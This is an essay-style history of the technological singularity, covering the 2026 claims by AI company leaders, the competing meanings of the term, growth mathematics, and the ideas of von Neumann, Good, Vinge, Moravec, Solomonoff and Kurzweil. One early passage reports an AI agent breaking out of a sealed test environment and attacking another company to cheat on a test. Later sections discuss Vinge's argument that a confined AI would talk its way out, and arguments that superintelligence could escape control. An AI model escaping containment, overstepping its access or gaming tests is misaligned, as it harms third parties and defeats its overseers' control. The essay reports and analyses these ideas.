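# Techno-Optimists, Techno-Pessimists and the Technological Singularity, from von Neumann to 2026

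## What a technological singularity is, and where people stand on it

A technological singularity is a point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that earlier ways of predicting human affairs stop working. The idea dates from the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann discussed it with his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, and nearly every modern version depends on artificial intelligence. People have always done the research that produces better machines. If machines did that research themselves, and did it better, human thinking would no longer limit the pace of progress, and nobody can be sure how fast it would go. For decades, mainly science fiction writers, futurists and a small circle of computer scientists discussed the subject. In 2026, several people who run or helped found the leading AI companies announced that the singularity had begun.

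### The declarations of 2026

Demis Hassabis, who founded Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, ended Google's developer conference on 19 May by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". A few hours later, he said he took the term to mean "the era that we're in" (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*).

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast released on 25 July, and he expected the result to be "hugely positive". OpenAI had just disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment, reached the internet and attacked another company, the AI platform Hugging Face, to cheat on a test. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and now a rival, replied to a post about this and other recent advances with "We are in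 the Singularity", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Musk had said much the same in January. In August the founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, though they called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", as Kahn (2026) noted in *Welcome to the singularity*.

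Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most careful case in a lecture on 17 October to economists, bankers and officials at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting in Bangkok. He published the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). "The singularity is here," he said, meaning that AI had begun to speed up science as a whole to a pace that people will struggle to follow. He pointed to AI solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed from scratch with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely.

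These statements are hard to combine into one claim. Altman's own are inconsistent. In June 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In July 2026 he placed the world in the singularity, and on 6 December he placed it "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the term has no agreed threshold that anyone could measure. Stripe's founders relied on their company's figures. Sign-ups rose 50% in a year, and the number of firms incorporating through its service more than doubled. Those are signs of a business boom, which an ordinary useful new technology could also produce.

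The critics used their own definitions. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still working on a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Altman and Jackson could agree on every fact about the incident and still disagree about whether the singularity has begun. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) presented Altman's July remark as a claim that AI can now improve itself, which goes beyond the words it quoted from him.

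### Three meanings of the word

Yudkowsky (2007), the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was already complaining that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He sorted the ideas into three schools and gave a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

*Accelerating change* is the view that technology speeds up its own development, so that change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. People tend to expect about as much change as they have lived through, which is too little. The strong form of the view holds that technological change follows such smooth curves, usually exponential, that one can predict roughly when a given invention will arrive. Yudkowsky named the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil as an advocate.

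The *event horizon* view, held by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, is named after the boundary of a black hole, beyond which no light can escape. Yudkowsky considered it the original meaning of "singularity". Human brains have produced all progress so far, and the core claim is that once something smarter takes over, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. The argument is that to predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue, you would have to play chess at its level, and the same should hold for any mind smarter than a human's.

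An *intelligence explosion*, an idea from the British mathematician I. J. Good, is a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology that raises intelligence further. The strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process reaches superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans in almost every field. Forethought's later paper *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes cases by how much of the industry AI would have to improve to produce runaway progress. Better software might be enough. If it is not, AI might also have to improve chip technology, and in the most demanding case chip production as well. AI will probably automate the software work first, and that loop also has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building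 a chip factory.

The core claims support one another, but the strong versions are incompatible. Suppose someone makes a prediction for 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That prediction contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which is that the future beyond that point is unpredictable. It also contradicts the strong version of the intelligence explosion, in which progress stops following the old curve once machines are doing the research. The strong event-horizon and intelligence-explosion claims also contradict each other, because saying that machines will rapidly reach superintelligence is itself a prediction about what happens after that point.

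Altman's essay draws on all three ideas. He opens by placing humanity past the event horizon, later describes progress as "one smooth curve", and calls AI's present help with AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces its more capable successors. Clark quoted Vinge's definition of the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded". But he also presented a model, an internal Anthropic projection that US output could approach $44 trillion by 2030, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026). Someone who believed in the strict event horizon would be unlikely to forecast national output four years ahead, so Clark's singularity seems to be accelerating change with the beginnings of a feedback loop. Hassabis's "era" fits none of the three ideas. Yudkowsky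 had also objected to definitions of that sort, on the grounds that a definition without premises and a conclusion is not yet a thesis.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

These meanings involve two kinds of growth that people often confuse. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

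Suppose an exponential economy and a hyperbolic economy both start at size 1 and double in the first 16 years. The exponential economy keeps doubling every 16 years. The hyperbolic economy's next doubling takes 8 years, the one after that 4, then 2, then 1, and so on.

| Years since the start | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 28 | 3.4 | 8 |
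| 30 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 31 | 3.8 | 32 |
| 32 | 4 | no value |

The sum 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … never passes 32, however many terms one adds. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 32 years. The formula behind the right-hand column is

size = 32 / (32 − *t*),

where *t* is the number of years since the start. The growth rate at any moment equals the size divided by 32: about 3% a year at the beginning, 6% when the economy has doubled, 12.5% when it has doubled again. In year 32 the formula requires a division by zero. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

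No real economy could follow this curve to the end. The tenth doubling would take eleven days, the twentieth sixteen minutes and the thirtieth less than a second, and houses and power stations cannot be built that fast. The formula even gives an economy of size minus four in year 40. The assumption that a larger economy always grows proportionally faster must fail some time before year 32, because land, energy or building time limits growth. A physicist who gets an infinity out of an equation usually concludes that the equation leaves something out, and the same conclusion is right here. The curve may still describe the past well, and it may correctly indicate that something has to change before year 32, but it does not predict an infinite economy.

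Exponential growth does not single out a date for the singularity, because the curve has the same shape at every point. Altman made this point when he wrote that it "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Anyone who predicts a year for the singularity while expecting smooth exponential progress must therefore base that year on something else, such as an estimate of when computers will match the brain.

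A chain reaction grows only exponentially if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement but every round of research takes equally long. For growth to be hyperbolic, the rounds must also get shorter. Vinge assumed that they would. In the passage that Clark read out in Bangkok, the more intelligent entities create their successors "on a still-shorter time scale".

### Two questions and three positions

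Arguments about the singularity mix two questions that are better kept separate: how fast and how large the change will be, and how good it will be for people.

Techno-optimists, such as Altman and Kurzweil, expect advanced AI to be very good for people on balance. Techno-pessimists expect it to be very bad, by default or on balance. Yudkowsky is now the best known of them, along with Nate Soares, his co-author on a 2025 book which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Sceptics of speed expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the computer did. They include the economist William Nordhaus and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology". A sceptic of speed may hold any view on whether the change will be good. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney rejected Altman's July claim within days,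 in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026). Rejecting that claim does not make someone a sceptic of speed, because they may still expect the singularity before long.

Optimists and pessimists often agree that change will be fast. The Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), quotes Hassabis as expecting ten times the effect of the industrial revolution at ten times the speed. In May, in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he spoke of four years or possibly less until artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In October he expected it in two to three years. Few techno-pessimists would say he overestimates the pace or scale of change. Yudkowsky listed himself in 2007 among the advocates of the intelligence explosion, and fast change is a premise of his pessimism.

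Clark is harder to classify because he expects great wealth and also fears a disaster. 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe, gives the starting point for his $44 trillion figure, a current US output of slightly over $30 trillion, and his condition that the technology keeps advancing. Even if none of the increase were inflation, that would be growth of 9 to 10% a year. This is several times what rich countries are used to but well short of explosive growth, the economists' term for growth about ten times as fast as normal. The day before his lecture, the head of the IMF had compared AI to a racing car that might leave the track. Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* that Clark thought it was worse than that, "Formula 1 at night without maybe brakes in the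 cars". Someone who thinks a very good outcome likely may still find the remaining risk intolerable. By December even Altman, a self-described "natural-born tech accelerationist", was asking for limits on self-improvement.

### What kind of evidence could decide

The three meanings of "singularity" call for different evidence. One can check the claim that change is accelerating against long series of population and economic output, and against what earlier forecasters expected by now. But nobody was counting for most of the period the long series cover, so the figures for the ancient world are reconstructions. Even if a curve fits them, the trend may later change.

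An intelligence explosion depends on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Economists can use growth theory to calculate how strong the loop must be for progress to speed up, and how weak for it to fade, but measuring its actual strength requires experiments on AI systems doing research and records from the companies that use them. The experiments tend to involve short tasks with a clear score. The companies choose what they publish and have a commercial interest in how their technology is seen. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to list its shares on the stock market when Clark told the IMF that the singularity was here.

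Economic statistics are evidence about a later stage. Productivity growth and the share of income going to owners of capital should start to change before machines take over most production, so economists can look for those changes. If neither has changed, the transformation has not reached the economy, though it could still be under way inside the laboratories. Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don’t*, reported a further worry from the Nobel laureate Michael Spence that the biggest economic transformation in history might barely show up in the statistics.

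Surveys, forecasting panels and financial markets are evidence of what people believe or will bet money on. How much weight that evidence deserves depends on how often such people have been right about similar things. Old documents can establish what von Neumann or Good claimed, which later writers have sometimes misreported, but they cannot establish that the claim was true.

The event horizon, the point beyond which forecasting fails, is awkward to confirm because nobody can use forecasting to show that forecasting will fail. At most, people could notice afterwards that methods that used to predict well had begun to fail.

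Little of this bears on whether the change would be good, since output could double every year whether people were treated well or no longer needed. Optimists and pessimists both rely mostly on argument to answer that question, and an argument establishes its conclusion only if its premises are true.

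## Von Neumann, Ulam and Good in the documents of the 1950s and 1960s

The only source for von Neumann's use of the word "singularity" is *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary that his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Ulam recalled a conversation that "centered on the ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in "the mode of human life". He wrote that this "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, and that "human affairs, as we know them" could not continue past that point.

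The sentence is Ulam's summary. He put quotation marks around the remark just before it and none around this one, so "singularity" may be von Neumann's word or Ulam's. He did not date the conversation, which could have taken place at any time from the 1930s on, since the two men had been friends for 25 years. On 30 December 1957 Ulam described his draft as "written in haste" (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958). The draft already had the sentence in its final wording. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the institute in Princeton where von Neumann had worked, replied that he "would not change a word". Ulam did revise other phrases on the same pages, so he had a chance to reconsider this one and kept it. Nobody else confirms the conversation. The mathematician Bochner (1958) did not mention it in his own *John von Neumann*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences.

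Ulam said nothing about intelligent machines here. He discussed von Neumann's work on computers a few pages later, without connecting it to the conversation. The preceding remark is about a different worry, that people might stop valuing abstract science. "The interests of humanity may change, the present curiosities in science may cease," von Neumann had told him. If the two remarks belong together, science might be among the human affairs that could not continue, which is nearly the reverse of the modern idea that science speeds up. But Ulam may have just put two memories about the future side by side.

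### What an essential singularity is

Ulam's readers were mathematicians, who knew "essential singularity" as a technical term from complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. One can picture complex numbers as points on a plane, with the ordinary numbers on a horizontal line and the multiples of *i*, the square root of −1, on a vertical line that crosses it at zero. A singularity is a point where an otherwise smooth function breaks down.

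The function 1/*z* has a simple pole at zero. Its size is 10 at a distance of 0.1 from zero and 100 at a distance of 0.01, in every direction. Multiplying the function by *z* removes the pole, since the result is 1 everywhere. The formula for hyperbolic growth, 32 / (32 − *t*), has a simple pole in year 32.

The function *e*^(1/*z*), where *e* is about 2.718, has an essential singularity at zero. Here the direction decides everything:

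| Approach to zero | Size at distance 0.1 | Size at distance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| From the positive side | 22,026 | about 3 × 10^43 |
| From the negative side | 0.000045 | about 4 × 10^−44 |
| Along the vertical line | 1 | 1 |

On the vertical line the size stays at 1, but the value runs round a circle faster and faster as *z* approaches 0 and never settles. Written as a series, the function is 1 + 1/*z* + 1/(2*z*²) + 1/(6*z*³) + …. Multiplying it by any power of *z* still leaves infinitely many terms that blow up. In the nineteenth century Émile Picard proved that however close one stays to an essential singularity, the function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception.

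If von Neumann meant the term technically, he meant that history was approaching a point where extrapolation gives no answer because every outcome lies close by, not that progress would become infinitely fast, which would be a pole. His meaning would then be closer to the event horizon than to hyperbolic growth.

One page later, Ulam used another term from the same branch of mathematics when he wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is known. The values of a smooth complex function on one small patch determine its values everywhere it can be smoothly extended, but no continuation can supply a value at an essential singularity. Together, the two remarks suggest that von Neumann forecast by extending the past and saw a point ahead where that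 method would fail.

This is an interpretation. Ulam did not connect the remarks, and "essential" may have had its everyday meaning. Straight after the singularity sentence, he turned to von Neumann's sense of humour and his "often ironical" comments on history "with a mathematician's formulation", so the remark may have been partly a joke. The analogy is also imperfect, because a mathematician can go around zero through the complex plane and work out exactly what *e*^(1/*z*) does on the other side, but there is no comparable way around a point in history.

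Continuation also requires near-perfect knowledge of the starting patch, since tiny errors there can become enormous farther out. Von Neumann's own forecasts were good for a while. As a young lecturer in Germany, he calculated that the universities would appoint about three professors in three years, while 40 lecturers were waiting. He also thought that political events would soon make intellectual work very difficult, and he took a post at Princeton. Ulam said that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were "amazingly correct". After the war, however, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately, and it did not. Ulam suspected that he had treated history as too rational, perhaps under the influence of game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice that von Neumann had largely founded. A friend's recollections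 are not enough to establish how often von Neumann was right, but they include one large error, which was too pessimistic.

### The crisis of 1955

Von Neumann came closest to the subject in print in an essay for the business magazine *Fortune*, part of a series on the America of 1980 called "The Fabulous Future". According to The Free Press, the other contributors, including the presidential candidate Adlai Stevenson and Chief Justice Earl Warren, were mostly cheerful. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann (1955) described a crisis that by 1980 would probably go far beyond anything before it.

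Von Neumann began with the industrial revolution, which had brought cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication, each making the other two more effective. He thought that states, armies and businesses had mostly used these gains to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things faster, because human reaction times and habits fix how long most things take. This growth absorbed the tensions that technology created as long as there was territory to expand into, but by 1955 the room had nearly run out. The clearest sign was that a minor invention in nuclear weapons might now decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure.

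Technology was still accelerating, and von Neumann thought that within a few decades energy might be free, automation would have spread, and people would be altering the climate on purpose. He saw all of these as useful and as potential weapons. He called the danger "intrinsic" because he thought that the more useful a technique was, the more it could destabilise the world.

He then considered the remedies, arguing that a ban on dangerous technologies would fail because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. Military secrecy keeps them apart for perhaps five years. A ban would also have to hold worldwide, and an authority able to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled their conflicts. He thought abolishing war would be better, but the revulsion against it after the First World War had lasted less than twenty years. He wrote that "for progress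 there is no cure" and that what remained was a long series of small, correct decisions.

The weakest part is the case against restraint. Von Neumann asserted that a separation of useful from harmful techniques would have to be permanent. He had just allowed that a few years of secrecy could matter in military affairs, but he did not explain why a delay would be worthless. He was also not a disinterested judge, since he was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission and chaired a committee on intercontinental missiles.

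Some of von Neumann's passages resemble the conversation Ulam remembered. Von Neumann wrote that nobody could say how the crisis would end "or to what state of affairs it will yield", and that most first guesses about the social effects of new technology had been wrong. But he traced the crisis to the planet's finite size, and he assumed that human reaction times still set the pace. Later writers on the singularity drop that assumption when they imagine machines doing the research.

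*Fortune* introduced von Neumann as a man of "constructive pessimism", and a later editor called the essay "characteristically pessimistic". These descriptions are only half right, because he also wrote that technologies are "always constructive and beneficial, directly or indirectly", and he ended with the hopeful remark that humanity seems to have "a congenital ability to come through, after varying amounts of trouble". He was optimistic about what technology could do but pessimistic about how governments would use it. He was neither a techno-optimist nor a techno-pessimist in the modern sense, because those terms are about advanced AI and he made no prediction about how it would affect people.

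### Machines that build machines

Von Neumann did take computers seriously. The largest machines he described in *Fortune* had up to 10,000 vacuum tubes and carried out many millions of steps a second, with a few errors a day or week. He called overall progress in control and communication "explosive". In a separate article on atomic defence, he estimated that the capacity of computers had nearly doubled every year since 1945, a thousandfold increase in a decade. But people planned the machines' steps in advance, and he expected computers to be used for things like industrial control, logistics and economic planning.

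Von Neumann's theory of automata was more radical. He presented it in five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Living things reproduce and still become more complicated over the generations, but machines that make machines seem bound to produce simpler and simpler ones, because a factory is more complicated than the things it makes. Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that he was looking for a threshold of complexity above which machines could also reproduce and become more complicated without outside control.

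Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine had three parts and a coded description of the whole machine. A constructor builds whatever the description specifies, a copier duplicates the description, and a controller runs the two in turn and puts the copy into the new machine. The new machine can do whatever its parent could. If a copying error changes the description without damaging the three parts, later generations inherit the change, and some changes may be improvements.

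Von Neumann concluded that certain abilities were enough to prevent degeneration. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists two of them: general-purpose computation and the capacity to build, which means handling energy as well as information. Mathematicians later made the threshold precise. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* proves that the threshold exists and that most systems that generate other systems lose some of this ability with every generation.

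A threshold beyond which machines have ever more complex descendants sounds much like an intelligence explosion. But von Neumann's machines would become more complex through evolution, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, so no machine would need to understand itself or design a better successor. The growth in complexity also need not be fast, since living things have been above the threshold for more than three billion years.

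Neither von Neumann nor Ulam connected von Neumann's automata with a singularity in any of these works. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Illness stopped von Neumann when he had only begun the work on automata, and he may have had ideas he never wrote down. People who credit him with the idea of an AI singularity are themselves combining his surviving theory of self-reproducing machines with a second-hand report of his remark about a singularity.

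### Earlier candidates

Several people had expected endless progress or a takeover by machines long before. The Marquis de Condorcet, in a 1795 sketch of human progress, held that human improvement has no fixed limit, but he relied on science and education and expected no sudden break. Samuel Butler argued in an 1863 newspaper letter, "Darwin among the Machines", that machines were evolving quickly and would one day rule, though he assumed that people would go on building them. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams came closer to the mathematics of the singularity, but without intelligent machines. He supposed that each phase of history lasts the square root of the number of years of the one before, and calculated that thought would reach its limit in 1921, or perhaps around 2025. In 1951 Alan Turing said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers",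 and that people should expect the machines to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He had in mind machines that learn, and did not base his case on machines designing better machines.

### Good's argument

That step came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that if people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and the baby Newton for slightly more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow. Good explained in a note that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever developed, which is a weaker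 claim than acceleration without end. In the same note, he cited his papers from 1951 and 1959. Muehlhauser dates the idea to the 1959 paper.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, dropped the lizard and argued from a definition:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
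3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good gave two reasons for thinking that an ultraintelligent machine could be built. He thought that large artificial neural networks might learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does, and that if a machine of ordinary human ability was possible, an ultraintelligent one could probably be built for double the cost. He gave no calculation to support the doubling.

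The third step is less secure than it looks, because Good compared the machine with any one person, but a large organisation would have built it, using decades of other people's engineering. A machine could be better than every member of that organisation and still be slower at designing its successor than the whole group. Running many copies might make up the difference, if there were enough hardware.

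"Unquestionably" is too strong for the fourth step. A better machine can make an improvement, but an explosion needs a long run of them, and each may be harder to find than the last. Judging whether the run would continue requires formal models, which Good did not offer. He did address one obstacle, a machine that refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that it could improve itself bit by bit by acquiring new equipment. In 1962 he had also considered whether machine intelligence has a ceiling, and judged it "odds on" that it does not. He noted then that a very large brain might be impossible to organise, just as companies and countries can grow too big. An associate editor of the 1962 volume, which Good edited, added a note that some scientific problems might take even an excellent artificial intelligence a very long time.

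Whether the explosion would benefit anyone depends on the proviso in the fifth step. The proviso seems circular, because people would need the machine's advice to control it but could safely rely on that advice only if the machine was already on their side. Good did not explain how to make a machine docile. The documentary filmmaker Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote the passage usually leave the proviso out.

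They also tend to leave out the paper's first sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good was less sure of this than the sentence suggests. He cited another writer's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". But he added that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make humanity "redundant". He thought it more likely than not that people would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

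### From survival to extinction

Good seems to have changed his mind about whether ultraintelligent machines would save humanity or destroy it. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. After he died in 2009, his longtime assistant Leslie Pendleton gave Barrat a copy. In it Good described the opening sentence of his 1965 paper as his words during the Cold War, and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

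Barrat, who published the passage, believes that an intelligence explosion would end badly. But he quotes the passage at length, and he had taken Good for an optimist until he read it. Good wrote "suspects" and gave one reason, the rivalry between countries. He had been more cheerful about that rivalry in 1962. He wrote then that if the first two machines were American and Russian, they would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into a single machine, which would open a route to world government.

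## Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil, 1983 to 2005

Vernor Vinge gave the singularity its modern meaning by tying it to minds smarter than any human's. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The entry *Singularity* in SF Dictionary, a historical dictionary of science fiction, reprints the main passage. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. As a novelist, he had found that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

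Vinge probably did not get the word from Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. In a 2001 interview quoted in the same dictionary, he mentioned the obituary only in connection with a search for precursors that he made about ten years after the panel, for a NASA talk. He seems to have identified von Neumann as a precursor only afterwards.

### Vinge's essay of 1993

The NASA talk became *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Vinge thought that superhuman intelligence might arise in a computer, or in a large network that "wakes up" together with its users. People might also become so closely linked to their computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before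 2005 or after 2030.

"For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," Vinge wrote. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb, which is why he said that von Neumann had seemed to be thinking of normal progress. In 2001 he added that he and von Neumann agreed that the situation would become unknowable but differed about the cause.

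Vinge had two reasons for expecting unpredictability. The first was that change would speed up. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that did this faster still might produce within a century what people had expected in a million years, if ever. The second reason, which Vinge thought mattered more, was that the new ideas would no longer come from people. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

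Vinge's argument is weakest in its step from "smarter" to "unknowable", and it works better as a warning about predicting details than as a case against all prediction. Someone who cannot foresee Deep Blue's moves can still safely predict that it will win. Vinge told *Wired* in 1995 that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", according to Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet. Yet in his essay he made several forecasts about what would come after the singularity, including that minds would copy and merge parts of themselves and that the idea of a separate self would lose its importance.

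Vinge did not expect anyone to be able to stop or contain the Singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. He thought confining the machine would fail too, because a prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly than he did would eventually talk his way out. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, he argued, so competitors would prefer more dangerous machines. He called human extinction one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI, but by the end of the essay he was no longer sure, since people carry a long evolutionary history of deadly competition.

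Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to arrive. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than people assumed, engineers would no longer be able to manage the complexity of chip design, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s. He thought people would probably remember the period as a golden age and as the end of progress.

### How Ulam's sentence became von Neumann's

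Vinge wrote that Ulam had "paraphrased" von Neumann, but in his next sentence said that von Neumann himself used the term. Later writers were less careful with the remark. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), Ray Kurzweil wrote that von Neumann "was quoted as saying" it, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) he called it "John von Neumann's statement". He also credited von Neumann with the idea that progress is exponential, though Ulam had written only that it was accelerating.

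The physicist Theodore Modis, one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics, made the same mistake of treating the sentence as a quotation. In *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), he argued that the word "appearance" strongly hints at an illusion. That argument depends on von Neumann's exact wording, but only Ulam's survives.

### Measuring the brain in computer instructions

Vinge based his dates on work by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who wanted to know how much computing the brain does. Moravec set out his method in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function is well understood and robot vision programs do something similar.

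The retina makes about a million edge and motion detections, ten times a second. A vision program needs roughly 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second. Moravec expected AI to become practical when that much computing power cost about $1,000, which he extrapolated would happen in the 2020s.

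As a check, he rated Deep Blue at 3 trillion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for Garry Kasparov's brain. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, and Moravec found it plausible that a person could apply a thirtieth of his brain to chess. This check is weak because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

The estimate also rose over the years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in the 1970s he had estimated the brain's computing power at one trillion operations a second. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion, and later he scaled by volume and got 100 trillion. A hundredfold error shifts the date by only seven to ten years at the pace of the 1990s, because it amounts to fewer than seven doublings. Larger errors were possible. Vinge mentioned a minority at a 1992 workshop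 who suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might be ten billion times too weak.

Moravec could not calculate when anyone would write the programs. He had observed that AI tends to improve as researchers get faster machines, and he expected this to continue. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought instead that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

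### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of inductive inference, had meanwhile turned something like Good's intelligence explosion into equations. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), he supposed that machines had become as capable as human computer scientists and that people kept buying more of them. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with today's size as 1. Let *x* be the computing power a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and *R* the rate of spending. Then

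d*c*/d*t* = *R x*  and  d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A c*.

The left-hand equation means that the community grows faster when computers are cheap. The right-hand one means that computers get cheaper faster when the community is large. Solomonoff chose *A* = 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double *x* every four years, as he thought it was then doing. Together the equations give

d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2.

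The *c*² makes growth hyperbolic. Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985, and that 10,000 such machines would match the whole profession. Forty years of falling prices would bring the cost of 10,000 machines down to $100 million. If people then spent $10 million a year, *R* would be 0.1 and the "infinity point" would follow after about 11 years, which is 2036 counting from 1985, if someone had worked out how to make the machines intelligent. He thought the general theory needed for this could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years.

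Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, but he thought the scientific community would very likely grow a hundredfold within those 11 years. In his model, *c* reaches 100 only about six weeks before the infinity point, so even this more cautious forecast depends on the equations holding almost until then.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil made a much broader claim, which he called the law of accelerating returns. He argued that any evolutionary process speeds up exponentially because each stage creates the tools for the next. Cells led to DNA, DNA eventually led to brains, and brains led to technology. The first technological steps, such as fire and the wheel, took tens of thousands of years, while in 2001 a fundamental change of method took only a few years. He also described a financial feedback loop, in which a technology attracts more money as it becomes more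 cost-effective, and the growth rate itself rises.

Kurzweil concluded that the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2000, based on the claim that the rate doubles every decade. He reached that figure by applying the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is about 15,000 years, and a century's worth of progress takes 30 calendar years rather than the 25 he gave. A larger problem is that there is no unit for measuring progress in general.

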